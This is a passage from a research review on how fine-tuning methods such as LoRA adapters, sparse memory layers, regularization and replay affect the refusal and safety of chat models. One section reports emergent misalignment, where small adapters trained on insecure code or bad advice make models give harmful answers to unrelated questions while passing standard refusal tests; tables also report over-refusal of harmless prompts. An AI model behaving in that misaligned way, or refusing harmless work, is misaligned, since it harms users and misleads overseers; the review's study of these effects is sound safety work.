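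In their own experiments, Vishnubhotla and colleagues used adapters of rank 16 and 64, attached either to two attention matrices in each layer or to all the main matrices, and kept the learning rate fixed. They mostly report the average and spread over the four combinations, so the results don't separate the effect of rank from that of the target matrices.

The number of passes had a clearer effect. The unsafe rate generally rose during the first one or two passes and then fell. After five passes, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as they had been originally. The last version usually had the highest task accuracy too, so stopping early to limit the damage could leave a developer with a less capable and less safe model. Longer training had the opposite effect in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiments, but their data taught harmful behaviour, whereas Vishnubhotla and colleagues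 used ordinary tasks.

The choice of settings can also matter as much as the choice of method. SafeLoRA projects an adapter's changes onto the difference between a chat model and its pretrained version when the changes diverge too far from that difference. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on school mathematics, the safest SafeLoRA version had an unsafe rate of 2.5% and solved 49.7% of the problems. The most accurate version had an unsafe rate of 3.2% and solved 67.8%. Ordinary LoRA had an unsafe rate of 6.9% and solved 68.5%. Choosing SafeLoRA's settings for safety alone would therefore have reduced the unsafe rate by 0.7 points but lowered accuracy by 18 points.

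### Broad misbehaviour from small adapters

Training adapters can misalign a model more than full fine-tuning on the same data, even though adapters have fewer trainable values. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. With rank-32 adapters throughout the network, 3.4% of the answers were coherent and misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. The adapters produced the effect in four of five runs.

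The two methods had used different learning rates, so the authors repeated the comparison with the same rate and the same training software. The adapters still gave 3.5% and full fine-tuning 0.1%. The authors also varied the adapters' rank in one series of runs.

| Adapter rank | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Insecure code on programming requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 1.4% |
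| 8 | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 5.4% |

The smallest adapters caused the most misbehaviour on unrelated subjects, even though they rarely wrote the insecure code they had been trained on. The learning rate also mattered. When it was about a third as high, the rank-1 adapter learned nothing and stayed harmless. But wherever the rank-1 and rank-64 adapters both learned the task, the rank-1 adapter produced more misalignment.

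Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the model already contains a direction associated with general misbehaviour. In their explanation, a small adapter can easily reduce its training error by strengthening that direction, while full fine-tuning is flexible enough to teach the model insecure code as a separate skill. In the late layers they examined, the adapter's weight changes were 3.7 times as concentrated on this direction as expected by chance, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning. They did not find this concentration for a second version of the direction, built without data from these models, so their explanation remains uncertain.

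Full fine-tuning doesn't always prevent misalignment either. Full fine-tuning of the same model on openly bad medical advice made about 22% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. In the versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, training on insecure code produced little misalignment at any adapter rank. Confining new learning to a small module can thus broaden its side effects, but the evidence for this comes mainly from one model and one kind of data.

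Those adapters were small in rank but present in every layer, but their effects may depend on a small part of the network. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained adapters throughout Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical, financial or sports advice. For each version, they selected five attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention part. All were in layers 17 to 22 of 36.

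Replacing the output of these five heads with the original model's output cut the share of misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial version, from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports version and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical one. Replacing random heads in the same layers had much less effect. The test used only nine prompts, and the search for heads excluded layers 23 and above. The heads are close to layers 20 to 26, which Zhu and colleagues associated with the refusal decision in the same model. But a head's output depends on its input from earlier layers, so adapters lower in the network may have caused much of the change.

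A single adapter can be enough to cause broad misalignment. Turner and colleagues showed this in 2025 with a rank-1 adapter, and Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by training one such adapter on risky financial advice. Having very few trainable values doesn't limit how strongly the adapter acts, because standard LoRA multiplies the product $BA$ by a constant divided by the rank. This factor was 256 for the single adapter and would be only 2 for the rank-32 adapters in the paper's comparison.

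About 40 examples of good financial advice made the misaligned model behave normally again, and it then resisted a second round of bad advice. This apparent resistance depended on the good answers being much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again.

They also tested their models on StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests, and found no strong sign of the misalignment. The models' answers to these requests stayed largely the same, even though the models gave harmful answers to innocent questions. A developer who checked a new adapter only by its refusal rate could therefore miss the problem.

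## Where memory layers sit and what has been measured

An adapter changes how its layer processes every token. A memory layer allows a narrower update, because the model reads only a few entries of a large table for each token, and training can change some entries while leaving the rest alone. Researchers hope this will let models keep learning without losing what they learned earlier. So far, safety has had little to do with the choice of which layers hold the table.

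### How a memory layer finds an entry

Each entry has a key $k_i$, which determines when the layer reads it, and a value $v_i$, which contributes to the output. For every token, the layer turns the incoming vector into a query $q$ and scores each key by its product with the query. It keeps a small set $I$ of the best-scoring entries and returns a weighted sum of their values:

$$y = \sum_{i \in I} p_i v_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_i}}{\sum_{j \in I} e^{q \cdot k_j}}.$$

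If the layer kept two entries with scores of 2 and 1, their weights would be 0.73 and 0.27. The version in *Memory Layers at Scale* also has a gate that can strengthen or weaken each component of the result, depending on the incoming vector.

Comparing the query with a million keys for every token would be slow. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) builds each key from two half-keys and splits the query in the same way. A thousand half-keys on each side give a million combinations, but the layer compares the query halves with only those 2,000 half-keys. It then searches the 1,024 combinations of the best 32 from each side.

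This shortcut never misses one of the 32 best full keys. A full key's score is the sum of its two half scores, so if one half ranks 33rd or lower, replacing it with each of the 32 best halves gives 32 full keys with higher scores.

### Choosing which entries to train

Lin and colleagues added a table of a million entries to a pretrained model with 1.3 billion parameters. For each token, the model makes four lookups of 32 entries, so it reads at most 128 of the million. Despite this sparsity, the model still forgot a good deal when the researchers trained every entry it read while processing the new data, probably because some entries also help with syntax and other general tasks.

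They therefore borrowed a rule from document search called TF-IDF, which ranks a word highly if one document uses it often and few other documents use it at all. Here, memory entries take the place of words, and batches of training text take the place of documents. Let $c(i)$ be the number of times the current batch reads entry $i$, and let $n_i$ be the number of background batches, out of $B$, that read it at least once. The score is

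$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log \frac{B+1}{n_i+1}.$$

Suppose a batch makes 10,000 reads and there are 1,000 background batches of ordinary pretraining text. Entry A gets 200 of the reads, but 900 of the background batches also read it, so its score is 0.02 × ln(1001/901), or about 0.002. Entry B gets only 50 reads, but four background batches read it, so its score is 0.005 × ln(1001/5), or about 0.026. Entry B ranks higher despite getting a quarter as many reads as Entry A.

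For single facts, training then changes only the values of the 500 highest-ranked entries in each batch. The other entries still contribute to the output.

In the main test, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, each from a batch of paraphrases. The researchers measured forgetting by the drop in its score on a separate set of questions, NaturalQuestions. At the same level of learning, the score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning. In a second test, on 1,824 passages from Wikipedia, the memory model again learned as much as the others and forgot less.

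Sparse memory fine-tuning benefited from using a different optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes) from the other two methods. But it still caused less forgetting when all three methods used the same one, so the optimizer explains only part of the difference.

How much the model forgets also depends on the background text. It forgot significantly more when Lin and colleagues used the trivia questions themselves as the background. The rule protects the entries that the model reads often when processing the background text, so it gives little protection to any ability missing from that text.

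### Adding memory to a chat model

Lin and colleagues' model was pretrained with memory layers. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, added them to an existing chat model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They replaced the feed-forward networks in layers 8, 12 and 16 with new memory layers, then trained these layers on general conversations to repair the damage caused by the replacement before teaching the model new facts.

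They also tried another way of choosing entries, based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. If $p(i)$ is an entry's share of the reads in the current batch and $b(i)$ its share in the background, the score is

$$p(i) \log \frac{p(i)}{b(i)}.$$

An entry with 2% of the reads in both the batch and the background scores zero. An entry with 0.5% of the reads in the batch and 0.01% in the background scores 0.005 × ln 50, or about 0.020.

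The KL rule caused slightly more forgetting than TF-IDF when the model learned from TriviaQA, but less when it learned from SimpleQA, another collection of factual questions. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the TriviaQA data conflicted with a constraint to stay close to the background distribution. That explanation doesn't fit their method, because the rule only ranks entries and doesn't limit how much their values can change.

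The same four researchers published a fuller comparison in May, *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026). They placed memory in layers 6, 12 and 18 of the same model. The memory replaced the feed-forward networks in one version and added its output to theirs in another. The researchers trained on 60,000 multiple-choice medical questions, using 512 entries per memory layer at each step. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

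| Method | Medical questions | Perplexity | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 13.1 | 25.6% |
| Memory replaces the network, KL rule | 35.4% | 16.6 | 17.9% |
| Memory added, KL rule | 36.9% | 12.7 | 25.2% |
| Memory added, TF-IDF rule | 34.6% | 12.8 | 25.5% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.5 | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 18.9 | 16.3% |

Added memory with the KL rule preserved the old abilities well, but it improved performance on the medical questions only about half as much as LoRA did. With the TF-IDF rule, the model learned almost nothing, so its good retention is unimpressive. Models with replaced networks learned little and forgot a lot.

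### The depth of the memory

Lin and colleagues replaced the feed-forward network in layer 12 of 22 with a memory layer. They didn't compare other depths. *Memory Layers at Scale* also put a single memory layer in the middle of the model, then tested different placements for several layers that share one memory table. The table below gives the error on the answers to two sets of factual questions and on general text.

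| Layers with memory | TriviaQA | NaturalQuestions | General text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8.34 | 12.13 | 2.11 |
| 8, 12, 16 | 7.64 | 11.79 | 2.07 |
| 12, 16, 20 | 7.54 | 11.60 | 2.08 |
| 4, 12, 20 | 7.20 | 11.32 | 2.06 |
| 5, 8, 11, 14, 17, 21 | 7.73 | 11.79 | 2.11 |

Three widely spaced memory layers around the middle worked best. With six, the model lost too many of its ordinary feed-forward networks. The comparison tested a single memory layer in only one position, so it doesn't show that a single layer has to be in the middle. Layers 4 and 20 are also far from the middle, which suggests that memory can be useful elsewhere.

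Later work has tested depth more directly, again measuring performance. *FactorEngram* (2026) tried a single memory module at different depths in a 24-layer model and found that performance generally improved from the earliest layers towards the middle. Its final design uses layers 10 and 12. *δ-mem* (2026) found that, in a 4-billion-parameter chat model, memory in the middle layers did better than memory in the front or back layers. The middle layers had an average score of 46.7%, compared with 48.0% for memory in every layer.

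*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) describes the trade-off behind such results. Memory placed in an early layer can recognize common local patterns so that later layers do not have to. But the vectors in early layers contain little information about the wider context, so the layer is less able to determine when the memory's contribution is relevant.

Li and colleagues' safety bands run from 19 to 38% of the network's depth in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 19 to 44% in Llama-2-7b-chat, 34 to 47% in Phi-3 and 33 to 61% in gemma-2b-it. Lin and colleagues' memory is at 55%, above the first three bands and inside gemma's. The memory layers are at 33, 50 and 67% in the April follow-up and at 25, 50 and 75% in the May one. The lowest memory layer in each follow-up falls within both Llama bands. The layer at 67% is within the range that Zhu and colleagues linked to the refusal decision in larger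 Qwen2.5 models.

These comparisons are rough because nobody has located a safety band in the models that received the memory, but researchers have tended to put memory in or near the region that a safety-based placement rule would exclude. Replacing a feed-forward network is also a bigger change than training it, because it discards whatever that network contributed to refusal.

### Why remembering facts doesn't show that refusal survived

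*Memory Layers at Scale*, Lin and colleagues, and the two follow-ups tested factual knowledge, language modelling and, in some cases, mathematics or programming, but none measured refusal. The omission is understandable for Lin and colleagues, whose pretrained model had no trained refusals to lose. The follow-ups used a chat model, so they could have tested refusal before and after adding the memory.

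Two training methods can preserve a model's general abilities equally well but differ greatly in how safe they leave it. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on four harmless tasks in sequence. Averaged over the four stages, ordinary fine-tuning and their method both scored 77.9% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but the unsafe rate was 44.2% with ordinary fine-tuning and 18.3% with their method.

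The way memory layers store facts is another reason for caution. In some of Lin and colleagues' examples, training 25 entries was enough for the model to answer a question about a new fact. Refusal probably doesn't depend on so few entries, because it has to work for thousands of differently worded requests. Refusal also depends on a choice the model makes at the start of its answer, and a small general shift towards compliance could change that choice without erasing any fact.

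The TF-IDF rule might even direct training towards entries that matter for refusal. Refusals are rare in ordinary pretraining text, so the model would access an entry that helps produce them in few background batches. If the model accessed that entry while processing new training data, the entry would rank highly and training could change it. This seems likely with harmful training data, because the model would access many of the same entries as it would for later harmful requests. Adding harmful requests and refusals to the background text might reduce this risk, but none of these papers tested it.

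Sparse updates, unlike adapters, can guarantee that a model's output for some texts stays exactly the same. If the model has a single memory layer with fixed keys and everything else is frozen, it reads the same entries for a given text before and after training. Its output for that text can change only if training changed one of those entries. This guarantee would fully protect refusal if new learning and harmful requests used separate parts of the table.

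The separation may not last. A thousand training steps that each change 500 entries could change up to half of a million-entry table, or less if some steps change the same entries. For a harmful request of 20 tokens, the model reads up to 2,560 entries, probably including some that have changed. Those changes may be harmless, but the guarantee no longer applies. With several memory layers, a change in the lowest one can also alter which entries the model reads in the others.

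### A memory trained for safety

*Safin-1* (Safin Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, September 2026) provides direct evidence that a memory can change safety behaviour while the rest of the model stays fixed. It describes models with 4 billion and 35 billion parameters, built on Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Most of their layers are recurrent, meaning they compress the text so far into a fixed-size matrix called a state. The models save copies of this state every 512 tokens and can read from these copies or skip them when processing each later token.

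The researchers put one extra matrix among the saved copies in each of 16 recurrent layers. Unlike the copies, these matrices come from training and don't depend on the current text. Together they form the "Safety State". If $S_t$ is the current state, $q_t$ the query at token $t$ and $A_j$ the stored matrices, the layer computes

$$o_t = S_t q_t + \sum_j \pi_{t,j} A_j q_t,$$

where the weights $\pi_{t,j}$ depend on the token and its context. The model can therefore use the Safety State heavily for one request and hardly at all for another.

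The team froze everything else and trained the Safety State on 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses and 915 harmless requests with helpful ones, each at three context lengths. For comparison, they trained a rank-8 LoRA adapter on the same data for the same number of steps. The unsafe rate below is the average over five sets of harmful requests, most of them jailbreaks. General ability is the average score on four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.

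| Model | Version | Unsafe rate | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Original | 6.7% | 8.6% | 71.6% |
| 4B | Safety State | 3.8% | 9.0% | 69.9% |
| 4B | LoRA | 5.3% | 13.6% | 69.1% |
| 35B | Original | 5.9% | 17.6% | 82.1% |
| 35B | Safety State | 2.8% | 19.6% | 78.6% |
| 35B | LoRA | 3.0% | 27.6% | 79.4% |

The Safety State made both models safer and caused much less over-refusal than LoRA. However, the larger model lost 3.4 points of general ability, with a drop of almost six on competition mathematics. In the smaller model, about two-thirds of the safety improvement came from one benchmark, FORTRESS, where the unsafe rate fell from 23.2% to 13.6%.

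This memory differs from Lin and colleagues' lookup table, and the team trained it to improve safety. But if training a memory can make a frozen model refuse more, training it on other data may well make the model refuse less. *Safin-1* doesn't test this, but it would be consistent with how a module below a frozen band can weaken the band's input and a module above it can override its output.

A developer can detach the Safety State without changing the rest of the model, which is useful for testing and repair. But anyone who controls the model's files can also remove the added protection this way. The October successor, *Safin-1.5* (2026), keeps the Safety State but adds replay of earlier examples and a check on safety and usefulness during further updates. It evidently doesn't rely on a separate memory alone to preserve safety.

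### Safety after several rounds of training

A system that keeps learning is updated many times, and small losses of safety could add up. The closest evidence comes from studies that fine-tuned a model on several tasks in turn. None of them includes a frozen band or a memory layer, so they show what other methods achieve but not how placement would perform.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on programming, German summaries and science questions, in all six orders. The Llama model's unsafe rate rose from 5.8% to an average of 33.5%, with final rates ranging from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order. Training on science questions first raised the rate only to 10.4%, but the runs that ended with them finished at an average of 47.7%. A test with one round of training could therefore badly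 underestimate the effect of the same data later in a sequence.

The damage also didn't grow steadily. In one task order, Mistral's unsafe rate rose from 52.1% to 72.9% after two tasks, then fell to 57.9% after the third. Neither model returned to its original level in any order.

### Regularization

Regularization penalizes changes that might harm earlier abilities. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates how important each weight $\theta_i$ was for safety, written $F_i$, and adds

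$$\frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i \left(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{safe}}\right)^2$$

to the training error. It resembles freezing, except that it holds important weights in place more or less firmly and doesn't fix a whole layer.

EWC has a poor record on safety. Alssum and colleagues studied only two steps, safety training followed by one new task. After training on school mathematics, the model's unsafe rate was 44.8% with EWC, 66.0% with ordinary fine-tuning, and 2.7% with Learning without Forgetting (LwF). LwF penalizes changes in the model's final activations on the new data but leaves the weights free to change. The model solved 20.4% of the mathematics problems with LwF and 24.8% after ordinary fine-tuning.

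Regularization gave uneven results over the four tasks in Bach and colleagues' experiments. The table shows unsafe rates averaged over the four stages. The KL penalty discourages changes in the model's output probabilities, and O-LoRA keeps each new adapter in directions perpendicular to the earlier ones.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
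| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Random fifth of the data | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Selected fifth of the data | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), a different team from the Guo and colleagues who used activation patching, combined several of these ideas in *SafeAnchor*. Their method estimates which directions in the adapter's weights matter for safety and removes most of the task's gradient along them. It also penalizes changes in answers to 500 safety examples and retrains on those examples if safety falls too far. After training on medical, legal and programming tasks with SafeAnchor, Llama-2-7B-Chat had a safety score of 85.2, compared with 91.4 originally, 43.6 after ordinary LoRA training and 52.1 with EWC. Its task score was 61.4, nearly as high as the 62.7 from ordinary LoRA training.

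The safety score averages refusal, truthfulness and lack of bias, so it isn't comparable with an unsafe rate. For ordinary LoRA, the three parts fell by a total of 143 points. Refusal can account for at most 100 of these, so truthfulness and lack of bias must have fallen by at least 43 points combined.

### Replay

Replay mixes examples of safe behaviour into each new round of training. Dark Experience Replay (DER) also stores the safe model's raw scores for each possible next token and trains the new model to reproduce them. Alssum and colleagues used 250 examples of safe behaviour alongside 5,000 mathematics examples, and replaced some of the mathematics examples with harmful ones.

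| Method | Unsafe, clean data | Unsafe, 10% harmful | Unsafe, 30% harmful | Harmless prompts refused, 10% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 84.8% | 1.3% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 2.7% | 59.9% | 3.0% |
| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.8% | 14.4% |

DER kept the unsafe rate below 5% with about 1,500 harmful examples in the data. In Lee and colleagues' tests, freezing 18 layers of Llama-3.1-8B left an unsafe rate of 42–66% with only 15 harmful examples. The models and training differ, so the comparison is inexact, but the gap is very large. LwF needs no stored safety examples and caused little over-refusal, but its unsafe rate jumped to 55.6% when 20% of the data was harmful.

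Ruellan and Benavides-Prado separated the two parts of replay, using 500 stored examples alongside 5,000 from each task. One version trained the model on the stored refusals and helpful answers, another trained it to match the original model's scores, and a third did both. They averaged the figures over three task orders.

| Training | Mistral unsafe | Mistral XSTest refused | Llama unsafe | Llama XSTest refused |
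|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 2.8% | 38.3% | 3.5% |
| Stored answers | 1.0% | 28.0% | 1.2% | 24.9% |
| Original scores | 46.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 1.4% | 10.5% |

Matching the original scores preserved the Llama model's safety almost perfectly without adding to its over-refusal. Mistral was already unsafe about half the time, and matching its original scores kept it that way. Training on the stored answers made both models much safer but also made them refuse about a quarter of the harmless prompts. Scores on the three tasks were similar across all the methods, so a customer who checked only those scores would not notice Mistral's unsafe responses or the refusals of harmless prompts.

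Freezing and careful placement can't make a model safer than it originally was, so a developer who wanted to make Mistral safer would also need to do some safety training.

### Selecting the training data

Replay needs a collection of safety examples. Bach and colleagues avoided needing one by choosing which of the new task's own examples to use. For each batch, they dropped examples with unusually high or low error, computed how strongly each remaining example would change the weights, and kept the 20% of the batch closest to the median. This method had the lowest average unsafe rate in all three models.

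Part of the benefit came from training on less data. In Llama-3.1-8B, training on a random fifth of each batch lowered the unsafe rate from 44.2% to 31.9%, and careful selection lowered it to 18.3%. On HarmBench, a different set of harmful requests, the unsafe rate was 5.0% with selection and 17.2% with random choice.

In a check of 10,000 everyday instructions, the examples with the largest gradients were mostly classification and other short-answer tasks, and their content wasn't especially sensitive. Their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for the moderate group. The researchers think that terse answers conflict with the longer style that chat models learn. Harmful examples with fluent, detailed answers might therefore have moderate gradients and pass the filter. The experiments used harmless tasks, so they don't settle whether this happens.

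Bach and colleagues also found that large-gradient examples weakly tended to push the final layer's weights back towards their pretrained values. They found no such tendency in the middle layers. If the drift begins in the final layer, freezing a middle band would not affect it.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's measurements give another reason not to rely on one middle region. They tracked the refusal direction at layer 16 of Mistral and layer 12 of Llama, both 32-layer models. In Mistral, ordinary training rotated the direction to a cosine of 0.74 with the original, and the unsafe rate was 69.6%. Training on stored answers rotated it about as far, to a cosine of 0.72, but the unsafe rate was only 1.0%.

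In Llama, removing the current refusal direction eliminated 71% of refusals in the model trained to match the original scores, but only 6% in the model trained on stored answers. The model trained on stored answers still refused harmful requests, but it no longer depended much on the direction the researchers had measured at layer 12.
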